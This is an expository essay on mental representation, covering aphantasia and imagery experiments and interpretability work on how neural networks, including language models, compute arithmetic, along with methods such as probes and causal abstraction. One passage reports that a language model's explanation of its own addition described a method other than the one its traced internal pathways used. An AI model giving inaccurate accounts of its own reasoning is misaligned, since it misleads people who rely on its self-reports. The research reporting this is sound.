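Michel and colleagues first cite mental rotation. Some people with aphantasia do it as accurately as anyone else and take longer for larger angles, which the researchers find difficult to explain if these people have no images at all. But the timing only suggests that people go through a series of intermediate orientations. As Anderson pointed out, a system that changes a stored number in equal steps would show the same pattern. People blind from birth also take longer for larger angles when they mentally rotate shapes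 they have felt, so any images involved don't have to be visual.

Their second piece of evidence comes from Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*. The 40 participants saw two striped patches for 0.4 seconds each, learned which one to remember, and ten seconds later turned a third patch to match it. The researchers could reconstruct the remembered orientation from activity in early visual cortex during the delay equally well in the 20 people with weak imagery and the 20 with strong imagery. In both groups, the information in visual cortex was closely related to how precisely people answered.

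This is better evidence of use than the stripes experiment provides, because the activity is related to success at a task. But it is still only a correlation, like the link between LIP activity and monkeys' choices. The weak imagers, whom Phillips describes as people with aphantasia, had an average VVIQ score of 40.75, well above any of the usual cut-offs for aphantasia. Most of what the study shows is therefore about people whose images are faint.

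Michel and colleagues also have to explain why the supposed images don't affect pupils, sweating or what people see first. They suggest that participants who believed they couldn't form images may not have tried. Phillips finds this implausible. Wicken and colleagues checked that people had understood the frightening stories, and most readers picture a story without trying. In the pupil experiment, the pupils of people with aphantasia still widened when the task was to imagine more shapes, which is a sign of effort.

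Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025), in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, tested for imagery without asking participants to visualize anything. Their 151 participants, 89 of them with aphantasia, first saw a red patch with horizontal stripes and a blue patch with vertical stripes 50 times each. Later, a red or blue disc appeared for 0.15 seconds before a striped patch, and participants reported the direction of the stripes. If the red disc automatically brought back an image of horizontal stripes, people should have responded faster to horizontal stripes than to vertical ones. Typical imagers did, but people with aphantasia showed no such advantage.

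Purkart and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia can't generate mental images. Their result makes lack of effort a less convincing explanation. But the task detects only states that speed up the perception of stripes, so it would miss a state that meant "horizontal" in a code that perception doesn't use.

### Whether the states resemble perception

*Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* draws a similar conclusion from Chang and colleagues' own results. It argues that the states in aphantasia shouldn't count as unconscious imagery, because they lack the perception-like pattern that usually accompanies mental imagery.

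The fact that visual cortex carries information about the stripes does not by itself show that there is an image of them. A note with "red stripes" written on it also carries information about the stripes, but it is not an image. This objection has less force against the weaker claim that people with aphantasia have an unconscious state about the stripes, since a state can be about the stripes whatever code it uses.

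The argument also depends on cross-decoding failing, but Horikawa (2025), in *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, reports that it succeeded. Horikawa scanned people with aphantasia while they looked at pictures of objects and while they tried to imagine them. Horikawa used brain activity during seeing to train decoders to predict the features that an artificial neural network had extracted from the pictures. The same decoders then predicted features of the imagined objects well enough to identify their categories more often than chance. They worked nearly as well as in typical imagers.

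The two results may be compatible. Chang and colleagues used stripes and looked only at the primary visual cortex, while Horikawa used objects and looked at several visual areas. Later visual areas might respond similarly when a person sees a leopard and when they recall what leopards look like without picturing one. Phillips mentions independent evidence that retrieving knowledge about an object's colour activates areas involved in seeing colour. If knowledge alone can produce a perception-like pattern, successful cross-decoding wouldn't prove that the person had a mental image.

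If Horikawa's decoders did detect something like an image, that would partly support Michel and colleagues but also make their view harder to defend. The more closely a state resembles the one involved in seeing, the more surprising it is that the state doesn't affect pupils or speed up responses to matching stripes.

Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, scanned four people, three of them with aphantasia, in four sessions each. They could decode the orientation of stripes from early visual cortex when participants saw, remembered or tried to imagine them. This suggests that Weber and colleagues' result may extend to people who really have aphantasia, though three people are too few to settle it. Hong and Yoon report no cross-decoding, so their results don't show whether the three states share a code. Both their study and Horikawa's are conference presentations that haven't yet had the scrutiny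 a full paper gets.

### Two attempts to block other strategies

If people with aphantasia succeed by putting things into words, making words harder to use should hurt their performance. Two experiments tested this in different ways.

Knight, Milton and Zeman (2022), at the University of Exeter, noted in *Memory without Imagery* that earlier studies had shown patterns for a second or more, which gives people time to describe them. To leave less time for finding a label, they showed a striped patch for only a quarter of a second, then covered it with random noise for a second so that no afterimage could help. About nine seconds later, people turned a wheel to show the direction of the stripes. On half the trials, they also had to remember the positions of four dots during the delay, which was meant to draw their attention away from the stripes.

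All 20 participants with aphantasia had the lowest possible VVIQ score. Knight and colleagues compared them with 17 typical imagers, after dropping five others who seemed to have answered carelessly. They expected the people with aphantasia to do worse, but found no significant difference. The average error across both groups was about 13 degrees (0.23 radians) without the dots and about 19 degrees with them. The evidence for equal performance was weak, since the data were only about 2.5 times more probable if the groups were equal than if they differed.

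Phillips says the task deliberately prevented non-visual encoding. Knight and colleagues are less confident, and think people with aphantasia most likely used a non-visual strategy anyway. The size of the errors supports their caution. The hours on a clock face are 30 degrees apart, so someone who remembered only the nearest hour would be off by 7.5 degrees on average. People in the study were off by 13 degrees, so a label like "two o'clock" would have been precise enough.

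The dot task was also poorly suited to blocking verbal strategies, because remembering positions should interfere with spatial imagery more than with a verbal label. If typical imagers had relied on images and people with aphantasia on words, the dots should have impaired the performance of typical imagers more. They didn't impair it significantly more, but the evidence on this point was even weaker. People in either group could also have remembered the movement needed to turn the wheel, or imagined tracing the stripes with a finger.

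In *The role of visual imagery and verbal coding in short-term memory*, Delhaye, Fritz and colleagues (2026) gave people time to look but made the shapes harder to describe. On each trial, 29 people with aphantasia and 49 typical imagers saw four coloured shapes for four seconds. After a one-second gap, they had to put each colour back on its shape. Some shapes were familiar, such as squares and triangles, and others were abstract.

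Both groups did better with the familiar shapes, so labels evidently help both. The abstract shapes didn't cause more trouble for people with aphantasia, although they should have if that group relied more on labels. The data were about four times more probable if the difficulty of naming affected both groups equally. People with aphantasia also performed well above chance with the abstract shapes.

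Delhaye and colleagues conclude that neither the experience of imagery nor verbal labelling is necessary for the task. The claim about labelling is doubtful, because the abstract shapes were hard but not impossible to name. A separate group of 17 people named 64% of them within four seconds, compared with 96% of the familiar shapes. Naming each abstract shape took about two seconds, so a participant could have named perhaps two of the four before they disappeared. The same eight abstract shapes also appeared an average of ten times each in every block of trials, so participants could have made up names and learned them.

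Because the colours remained easy to name throughout, someone could have remembered a shape's outline or position through spatial imagery and attached the word "green" to it. Making the shapes harder to name would barely affect this mixed strategy, since it needs neither a name for the shape nor a visual image of the colour.

Delhaye and colleagues also included trials on which people had to make pairs they had *not* seen, to separate deliberate from automatic memory. Suppose someone recreates 50% of the original pairs when trying to, and 10% when trying to avoid them. The estimate for deliberate memory is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the estimate for automatic memory is 0.1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. The groups didn't clearly differ on either measure. But saying a label to oneself and deliberately holding an image in mind both count as deliberate memory, so two groups could get the same scores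 with different strategies.

Their results also raise a difficulty for Phillips. In this sample, people with aphantasia rated their spatial imagery at 29.4 out of 55 on average, compared with 32.9 for typical imagers. The difference in object imagery was far larger, so spatial imagery may still be mostly intact. But not everyone with aphantasia seems to have kept it in full.

Both teams suggest having people repeat a word aloud during the task as a next step, though people could still use imagined movements and spatial imagery. To show that people use the state in visual cortex, researchers would also need to disrupt it during the block.

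### When a state counts as imagery

Suppose someone with aphantasia correctly remembers that a line was tilted 60 degrees to the right of vertical. The state that produces the answer could be the phrase "two o'clock", a planned hand movement, a schematic sense of direction or a pattern in visual cortex. Any of these could represent that tilt. But the phrase isn't an image, so a state can have the right content without being imagery.

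Cabbai, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, say that the usual definition of imagery requires both a sensory representation that resembles perception without resulting from it and an accompanying experience. On this definition, "unconscious imagery" is a contradiction. Michel and colleagues require only the representation. Some of their disagreement with their critics is therefore about the word "imagery", but how closely the state resembles perception, and in what respects, is a factual question.

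A mental image can't have the same producer as perception, since an image that came from the eyes would just be seeing. How the image starts doesn't seem to matter much either. One person may picture an apple because they heard the word and another because they remember their breakfast, and we would say that both have images. This poses some difficulty for production theories of content. If a pattern in visual cortex has the function of being caused by stripes in front of the eyes, then imagining stripes would be a kind of error. To avoid this, a production theorist would have to say that the brain can use the same pattern for a second purpose, and that the pattern has a separate function in that use.

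Differences in readers, the systems that use a state, seem more important. In typical imagers, the state that helps them remember a pattern may also affect their pupils, their sweating and what they see next. Suppose that in aphantasia an identical state occurs in visual cortex, but only the system that controls the answer reads it. On a reader-based account, the state could represent "tilted 60 degrees" for that system, as it does in typical imagers. Whether it counts as imagery would then depend on how many of the usual readers imagery requires. If the code also differed, as Chang and colleagues' results suggest, there would be little reason to call the state a visual image, although it could still be about the line.

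These possibilities have different consequences for experience. Chang and colleagues say that their results challenge the classic view that activity in the primary visual cortex should produce visual experience. A defender of that view could reply that only perception-like activity produces visual experience, and that the activity in aphantasia isn't perception-like. Horikawa's results would undermine this reply if they hold up in the primary visual cortex. Experience would then have to depend on something besides the content and code of the state, perhaps its strength or which other processes use it.

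All of this assumes that people with aphantasia have no relevant experience, which Phillips doubts. In a survey by Zeman and colleagues, 30% of people with the lowest possible VVIQ score said they had brief flashes of imagery. If Phillips is right, many people with aphantasia are conscious of a figure turning or of where a line points, but don't report this because the questionnaire asks only about pictures. The state that guides their answers could then be conscious and have the same spatial content as a typical imager's, without looking like anything.

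## Artificial networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms

Researchers can read every internal state of an artificial neural network directly, whereas those who study aphantasia have to infer a person's strategy from reports, errors and blood flow. Even so, it can be hard to tell whether two networks do a task the same way.

An artificial neural network is a calculation that runs in stages, or layers. Each layer consists of units, and a unit's activation is the number it holds for the current input. To get that number, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. Most networks then transform the sum, for example by replacing it with zero if it is negative. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with every input.

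### One function, several hidden layers

Suppose a network has to compute the price of an order of pens at £3 each and pencils at £1 each. Between its input and its output it has a "hidden" layer of two units, which only take weighted sums. At least three sets of weights would work:

| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | Four pens and two pencils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pens | Pencils | 3 × first + second | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 |
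| B | All items | Pencils | 3 × first − 2 × second | 3 × 6 − 2 × 2 = 14 |
| C | Total price | Always 0 | First | 14 |

Network B in effect adds £3 for every item and then subtracts £2 for each pencil. Its hidden layer carries the same information as A's, because subtracting the second activation from the first gives the number of pens. Anderson described this kind of recoding, and it means the two layers, each taken as a whole, can have the same content. But their first units differ in content, because B's method makes sense only if its first unit stands for all the items, while A's stands for pens.

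Network C differs in content on either view. Four pens and two pencils put its hidden layer into the same state as fourteen pencils do, so the state can't represent how many pens there are.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in two-layer linear networks like these. They call representations like A's and B's task-agnostic, because the similarities between hidden states depend on which of these sets of weights a network has. For example, one pen and one pencil give activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, which don't overlap, but (1, 0) and (1, 1) in B, which do. If a network keeps its hidden activations and outgoing weights as small as possible, however, the training data alone determine the similarities. They call these representations task-specific, and C, suitably rescaled, is an example.

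They also found that resistance to noise in the weights favours a task-specific representation, while accuracy on new data and resistance to noise in the input do not. The hidden activation multiplies any error in an outgoing weight, and the outgoing weight multiplies any error in an incoming one, so small activations and outgoing weights limit the resulting error in the output. Connections in the brain fluctuate too, and Braun and colleagues suggest that a need to withstand such noise may help explain why brains and networks sometimes arrive at similar representations.

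Nonlinear networks have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

This complicates a common way of comparing brains with networks, which is to test how well the activity of one predicts the activity of the other. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, the prediction scores depended mainly on whether the representations were task-specific, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

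### Adding on a clock

Networks A and B are simple enough to compare by eye. Researchers have debated at greater length whether networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, use different algorithms.

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. A network can do such sums by placing each number *n* on a circle at an angle of 30*n* degrees and storing the cosine and sine of the angle as two activations. Nine is at 270° and seven at 210°. The angles add up to 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°, the position of 4.

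In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do addition on a "clock" with 59 numbers. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to move information between parts of the input. The paper describes two ways of getting from the two numbers' points on the clock to the answer.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles by multiplying coordinates. For 9 + 7 it computes

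- cos 270° × cos 210° − sin 270° × sin 210° = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5
- sin 270° × cos 210° + cos 270° × sin 210° = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 120°, so the answer is 4.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 9 and 7 is inside the circle, at 240°. The midpoint between 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, is at 60°, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs that sum to 4 have midpoints on this one line, and each other sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the midpoint's line. Doubling the angle would do this, since 60° and 240° both give 120°. The network can approximate doubling with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and units that replace negative numbers with zero compute absolute values easily.

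The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums are 12 and 2. Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

Zhong and colleagues found signs of this weakness in a network whose attention they had held constant. When they restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right and failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a network with ordinary attention got every sum right. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the score for the correct answer was of the distance between the two numbers. The constant-attention network scored 0.17, as expected for the Pizza algorithm, and the ordinary-attention network scored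 0.85. Other networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

The two algorithms start with states that represent the same numbers and end with states that represent the same sum, but their intermediate states differ. In the Clock algorithm, 9 + 7 and 10 + 6 lead to the same point. In the Pizza algorithm, the midpoint for 9 + 7 is 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge and the midpoint for 10 + 6 is only 0.5, so the state also carries information about how far apart the numbers are. If a state represents everything it carries information about, the intermediate states have different contents in the two algorithms. On Shea's theory they probably don't, because only the midpoint's direction helps to explain how the network gets the right answer. The information about how far apart the numbers are is a by-product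 that makes the method less reliable.

### One algorithm after all?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes whether trained networks divide into Clocks and Pizzas. It argues that both are versions of a more abstract method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a problem about remainders be split into smaller ones. For example, 9 + 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and of 0 when divided by 4, and 4 is the only number on a 12-hour clock with both of those remainders.

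Since 59 is prime, an exact split like this is impossible. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use an approximate version instead. Each unit responds to a set of numbers that are neighbours on one of the circles, and combining several circles singles out the answer. The number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks also have the same internal geometry. They examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type, looking at groups of units belonging to a single circle. In both networks, the states filled a disc, as midpoints would, rather than lying on the edge of a circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained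 networks showed much the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

This is strong evidence against a sharp division, particularly since it includes the original networks. If it is right, the scores of 0.17 and 0.85 presumably reflect a difference of degree. But a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, arranged its states in the shape of a doughnut's surface. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened version of this shape, and count both as instances of one general solution. Flattening loses information, however, because different pairs of numbers fall on the same point at the centre of the disc, whereas the doughnut keeps the two numbers separate. Whether the networks use one algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description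 includes, as it does for animals that count from the left or from the right.

### How language models add

Language models learn to add while learning to predict text, which contains sums of many kinds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two pathways that run in parallel:

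1. One pathway works with rough sizes. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "near 92".
2. The other works with final digits. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "ends in 5".
3. The results together give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the traced pathways were the same as before, so the model's explanation is poor evidence of its strategy. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

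The two methods also differ in the contents of their intermediate states. The schoolbook method needs a state that means "carry 1" but doesn't need one that means "near 92".

The "6 plus 9" state was also active outside plain sums, in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation where the model had to work out the year of a journal's 36th volume. Replacing it in the citation with the state for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. As with Shea's register for numbers of sights and sounds, content about addition explains all these uses better than content about journals or astronomy.

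Two other papers describe arithmetic differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) holds that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules carried out by particular neurons. It classifies one neuron, for example, as responding to results between 4 and 6. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, using the Clock algorithm. A helix is like a number line wound around a cylinder, so distance along it gives a number's size and position around it gives a remainder. One of these models, GPT-J, gets 80.5% of two-digit additions right, according to a summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics.

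These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. "Ends in 5" is a position on a circle of ten numbers, and "near 92" is a rough position along a line. One researcher could find a collection of rules by examining neurons one at a time, while another could find a rotation in the same network by examining the whole population. But the studies used different models and methods, so the models may also work differently.

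### Llama and the months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It got 82% right for gaps of up to a year. The model seems to turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and turn 14 into February. Like other language models, it also represents the months in a circle, so one might expect it to move round that circle instead.

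The addition itself uses circles, but they suit ordinary numbers better than months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains how they work for 6 + 8. On a circle of two numbers, where counting returns to 0 after 1, the result is 0. On circles of five and ten numbers, it is 4. The number 14 fits all three results, but so do 4 and 24, and larger circles rule those out. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. The same neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

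In this case, the algorithms differ in what their internal states represent. A network that moved round a circle of twelve months would be in the same state for sums of 2 and 14, since both mean February, but Llama is in a different state for each. When the researchers copied the state from a question about months into a plain addition problem, the model often gave the sum, such as 14, and never named a month. It sometimes gave 114, which has the same position as 14 on every circle of up to 100 numbers.

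The intermediate state also helps to locate errors. Among the questions about months that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state gave the correct sum in 63% of tests. So the model often adds correctly, but its later layers fail to turn a number like 30 into a month.

A follow-up study suggests that the circles are only part of the explanation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 1,074 questions about months, with gaps of up to 95 months. It got 36.3% right. Further training on correct answers raised this to 71.9% and made the circles sharper. The researchers then trained the model only to make its circles more regular, without showing it any correct answers, and it reached 73.3%.

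But when they copied just the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Both kinds of training must therefore have changed something else that matters. Todd and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models' activations differed most. This is evidence against any account in which the circles alone explain how well the model adds, though it doesn't show that the circles are irrelevant. Neither study shows how larger and more recent models add.

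### Studying a network and studying a brain

Researchers know every weight in Llama and can record every activation, whereas recordings from an animal's brain usually cover only a small sample of its neurons. But complete access doesn't guarantee an explanation, and the two sides in the dispute about Clocks and Pizzas described the same files differently. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that it examines a simplified substitute for the model. Some disagreements about strategies in the brain might therefore remain even with a perfect recording.

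A network with fixed weights also goes through the same states each time it gets the same input, so researchers can change one thing and attribute any difference to that change. Lindsey and colleagues tested their features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Unlike an animal, a network with fixed weights can't learn a new strategy through practice during an experiment. Researchers can also train hundreds of networks on the same data from different starting weights to see which features of a solution recur.

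Networks also have no evolutionary history, so theories that tie content to evolution seem to imply that a language model represents nothing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that training can take the place of evolution, as learning does on Shea's account. Training shapes the weights according to how well the network performs, so it can help explain why a state is there and what it is for. It also leaves a better record than evolution, since researchers can keep the data and the measure of error.

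Landau and Keren use this point against the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the claim that large models develop similar internal states because they all approximate the structure of one reality. They argue that similarity between two models' states can't establish what either model represents. For example, a network that awards three points for each win and one for each draw could have exactly the same weights and go through the same states as Network A, which prices pens and pencils. If the two differ in content, the difference must come from what each learned to do and how something else uses its output.

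## How researchers test what a network's internal state represents

Much of the evidence about what networks represent comes from probes, decoders that researchers train on a network's activations. If a probe predicts a property of the input well, researchers conclude that the network has learned information relevant to that property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that how well a probe predicts depends on the choice of probe and training data as well as on the network.

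Suppose a network receives three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and gives their sum. Does it have a state that represents *a* + *b*? Here are three invented networks that always add correctly:

| Network | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | *a* + *b*; *c* | Sum of both units |
| Idle | *a* + *b*; *a*; *b* + *c* | Sum of the second and third units |
| Direct | *a*; *b*; *c* | Sum of all three units |

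A linear probe could predict *a* + *b* perfectly from any of these hidden layers. In the staged network, it would read a unit that the output depends on, but in the idle network it could read one that has no effect on the output. No unit in the direct network holds *a* + *b*, so the probe would have to add the first two units itself.

A more powerful probe can compute even more of the answer itself, rather than reading it from the network's internal state. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for example by measuring how much a probe can memorise. But according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the field never settled how complex a probe should be.

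How much this matters depends on what representation requires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with informational theories of content, and argues that if representing something just means carrying information about it, nothing in particular prevents language models from representing the world. By that standard, all three networks represent *a* + *b*.

### Harding's three criteria

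Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard in 2023. As Geiger and colleagues (Harding is one of them) summarise it, a state R represents a property P in a given task if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** R carries information about P.
- **Use:** The system uses that information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** R could misrepresent P.

When the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the first unit of the staged network has an activation of 5. This activation always equals *a* + *b*, so it carries information about that sum, and the network uses the information when it adds 4 to get 9. If a fault sets the activation to 7, the unit misrepresents 2 + 3 and the network outputs 11. The first unit of the idle network also carries information about *a* + *b*, but the network doesn't use it, since changing the unit never affects the output.

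Under Harding's standard, a state counts as representing something only relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes the conclusions less general. For example, a single content explains the effects of the "6 plus 9" state in Claude 3.5 Haiku in both plain sums and journal citations. Separate conclusions for the two tasks would not explain why the same state helps with both.

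The same paper drops the third condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success and failure. That may be reasonable when testing whether a state represents anything, but finding out *what* it represents still requires knowing when it would be wrong.

### Swapping states between inputs

To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change it. Causal abstraction is a framework for doing this systematically. It asks whether changes to a network's states have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. For the staged network, the test goes as follows:

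1. Propose an algorithm: compute *s* = *a* + *b*, then compute *s* + *c*.
2. Match its variables to internal states. Here *s* corresponds to the first unit.
3. Run the network on two inputs, such as (2, 3, 4) and (5, 1, 7). The outputs are 9 and 13, and *s* is 5 and 6.
4. Run the first input again, but give the first unit its activation from the second input, 6.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which predicts 6 + 4 = 10.
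6. Compare the network's output with the prediction, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the proportion of correct predictions. The staged network gives 10, as predicted. This is a demanding test because 10 is not the correct answer to either of the original sums. If we match *s* to the first unit of the idle network, the network's output stays at 9, so the swap reveals a difference that the probe did not detect.

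Trained networks seldom represent a quantity in a single dedicated unit. Two units can represent two quantities jointly, like the pair of cells that fired at *c* + *m* and *c* − *m*. Researchers therefore often treat the activations as coordinates of a point and rotate the axes before swapping any values. They train the rotation so that the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. Researchers could not match the two-step algorithm for this task to groups of individual units. After rotating the axes, they found states that behaved like the algorithm's variables, including one for whether a pair matched.

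### From causal role to content

Geiger and colleagues suggest that a physical state gets its content from the variable it implements. If the staged network runs the proposed algorithm and its inputs stand for *a*, *b* and *c*, its first unit stands for *a* + *b*. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, so the method assigns contents to the states in between.

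Misrepresentation is hard to identify with these swaps. Suppose a trained network makes one mistake. Given 7 and 8, its first unit takes the value 14. If the network's algorithm is "add the first two numbers", the unit misrepresents their sum. But the algorithm "add the first two numbers, except that 7 and 8 make 14" fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm 14 is correct. Geiger and colleagues mention two reasons for preferring the first algorithm, neither of which the swaps alone provide. A larger system might treat the network's answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might be a better guide to what the network will do.

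Geiger and colleagues give the most weight to prediction. If the child who compares two shapes and two faces has a state that means "same", we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state represented at most sameness within some limited domain. Similarly, they cite a finding that locating an algorithm's variables in language models helped researchers predict whether a model would handle variations on a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

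### When any matching is allowed

The idle network failed the swap test, but it would pass if the matching were less restricted. In that network, the second unit plus the third minus the first always equals *c*. Suppose a researcher matches *c* to that combination, and holds both the combination and the second unit fixed whenever *s* changes. Raising the first unit from 5 to 6 then requires raising the third from 7 to 8. The output becomes 2 + 8 = 10, as the algorithm predicts.

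The first unit still affects nothing. The change to the third unit causes the entire effect, and the researcher's matching linked the two units. This result is possible because the axes used here are skewed rather than just rotated.

Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that does the task, provided the matching can be arbitrarily complicated and the network meets a few conditions. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell the inputs apart, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is big enough to accommodate the algorithm.

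Sutter and colleagues also matched algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other person's name. With a flexible, non-linear matching, they reached a swap accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights.

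But the matching failed on names it had not been trained on, which suggests that it had partly memorised how to get the right outputs for particular names. Testing on new names serves the same purpose as testing animals on new stimuli, and a matching that still works on new names is much better evidence about the network.

Flexible matchings sometimes failed even on familiar kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues also tried to match three algorithms to a small network that compared pairs of objects. Two fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The third, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their matching wasn't powerful enough. Geiger and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that such matchings are strikingly hard to learn, but that was true of only one of these three algorithms.

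Rotations gave more believable results. On a language model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so a rotation may also add something the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that this rise alongside learning favours rotations.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be matched to it, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A theory that derives content from the algorithm depends on this distinction. Without it, the idle network's first unit would represent *a* + *b* because of something the researcher did.

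### Several explanations of one network

Even with simple matchings, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. In the direct network, we could treat the first two units as the state for *a* + *b*. Swapping both gives 5 + 1 + 4 = 10, as predicted. But we could also propose that the network computes *b* + *c* first, and treat the last two units as the state for that sum. Swapping those gives 2 + 1 + 7 = 10, also as predicted.

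Testing more inputs wouldn't help, because both algorithms pass every such test. A better description is that the network adds all three numbers in one step. We can use this description to predict what happens when we change any single unit, and it includes no state for *a* + *b*.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

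Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for this function and found 159 matches with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 sub-networks that each computed the function on their own. Each sub-network had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

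Not all of these matches differ in the content they assign. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and such explanations can assign the same contents to different vehicles. Cases where the algorithms differ are more troubling, because one algorithm might require a state that means "at least one input is 1" and another a state that means "only the first input is 1".

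The task may also exaggerate the problem. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise, so an algorithm has few cases to get right. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four functions at once. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers. Researchers don't yet know whether language models have the same problem.

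### Strong signals and important ones

Researchers often look at a network's activity before they have an algorithm to propose, and the features that stand out may not be the ones that matter most. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to compute two features of its input, an easy one that required only a weighted sum and a hard one. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, and it used the same layer in the same way to produce both outputs. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in that layer's activity, and the hard feature for only about 5%.

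Principal component analysis finds the directions of largest variation, so it picked out the easy feature and largely missed the hard one. Analyses of individual units had a similar bias, because even units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. One common method checks whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. By this measure, a network that computed both features closely resembled one that computed only the easy feature and differed greatly from one that computed only the hard feature. In another comparison, networks that had learned the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks that had learned easy tasks.

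Lampinen and colleagues give two main causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each of which discards different information, so networks that give all the same answers can have quite different internal states.

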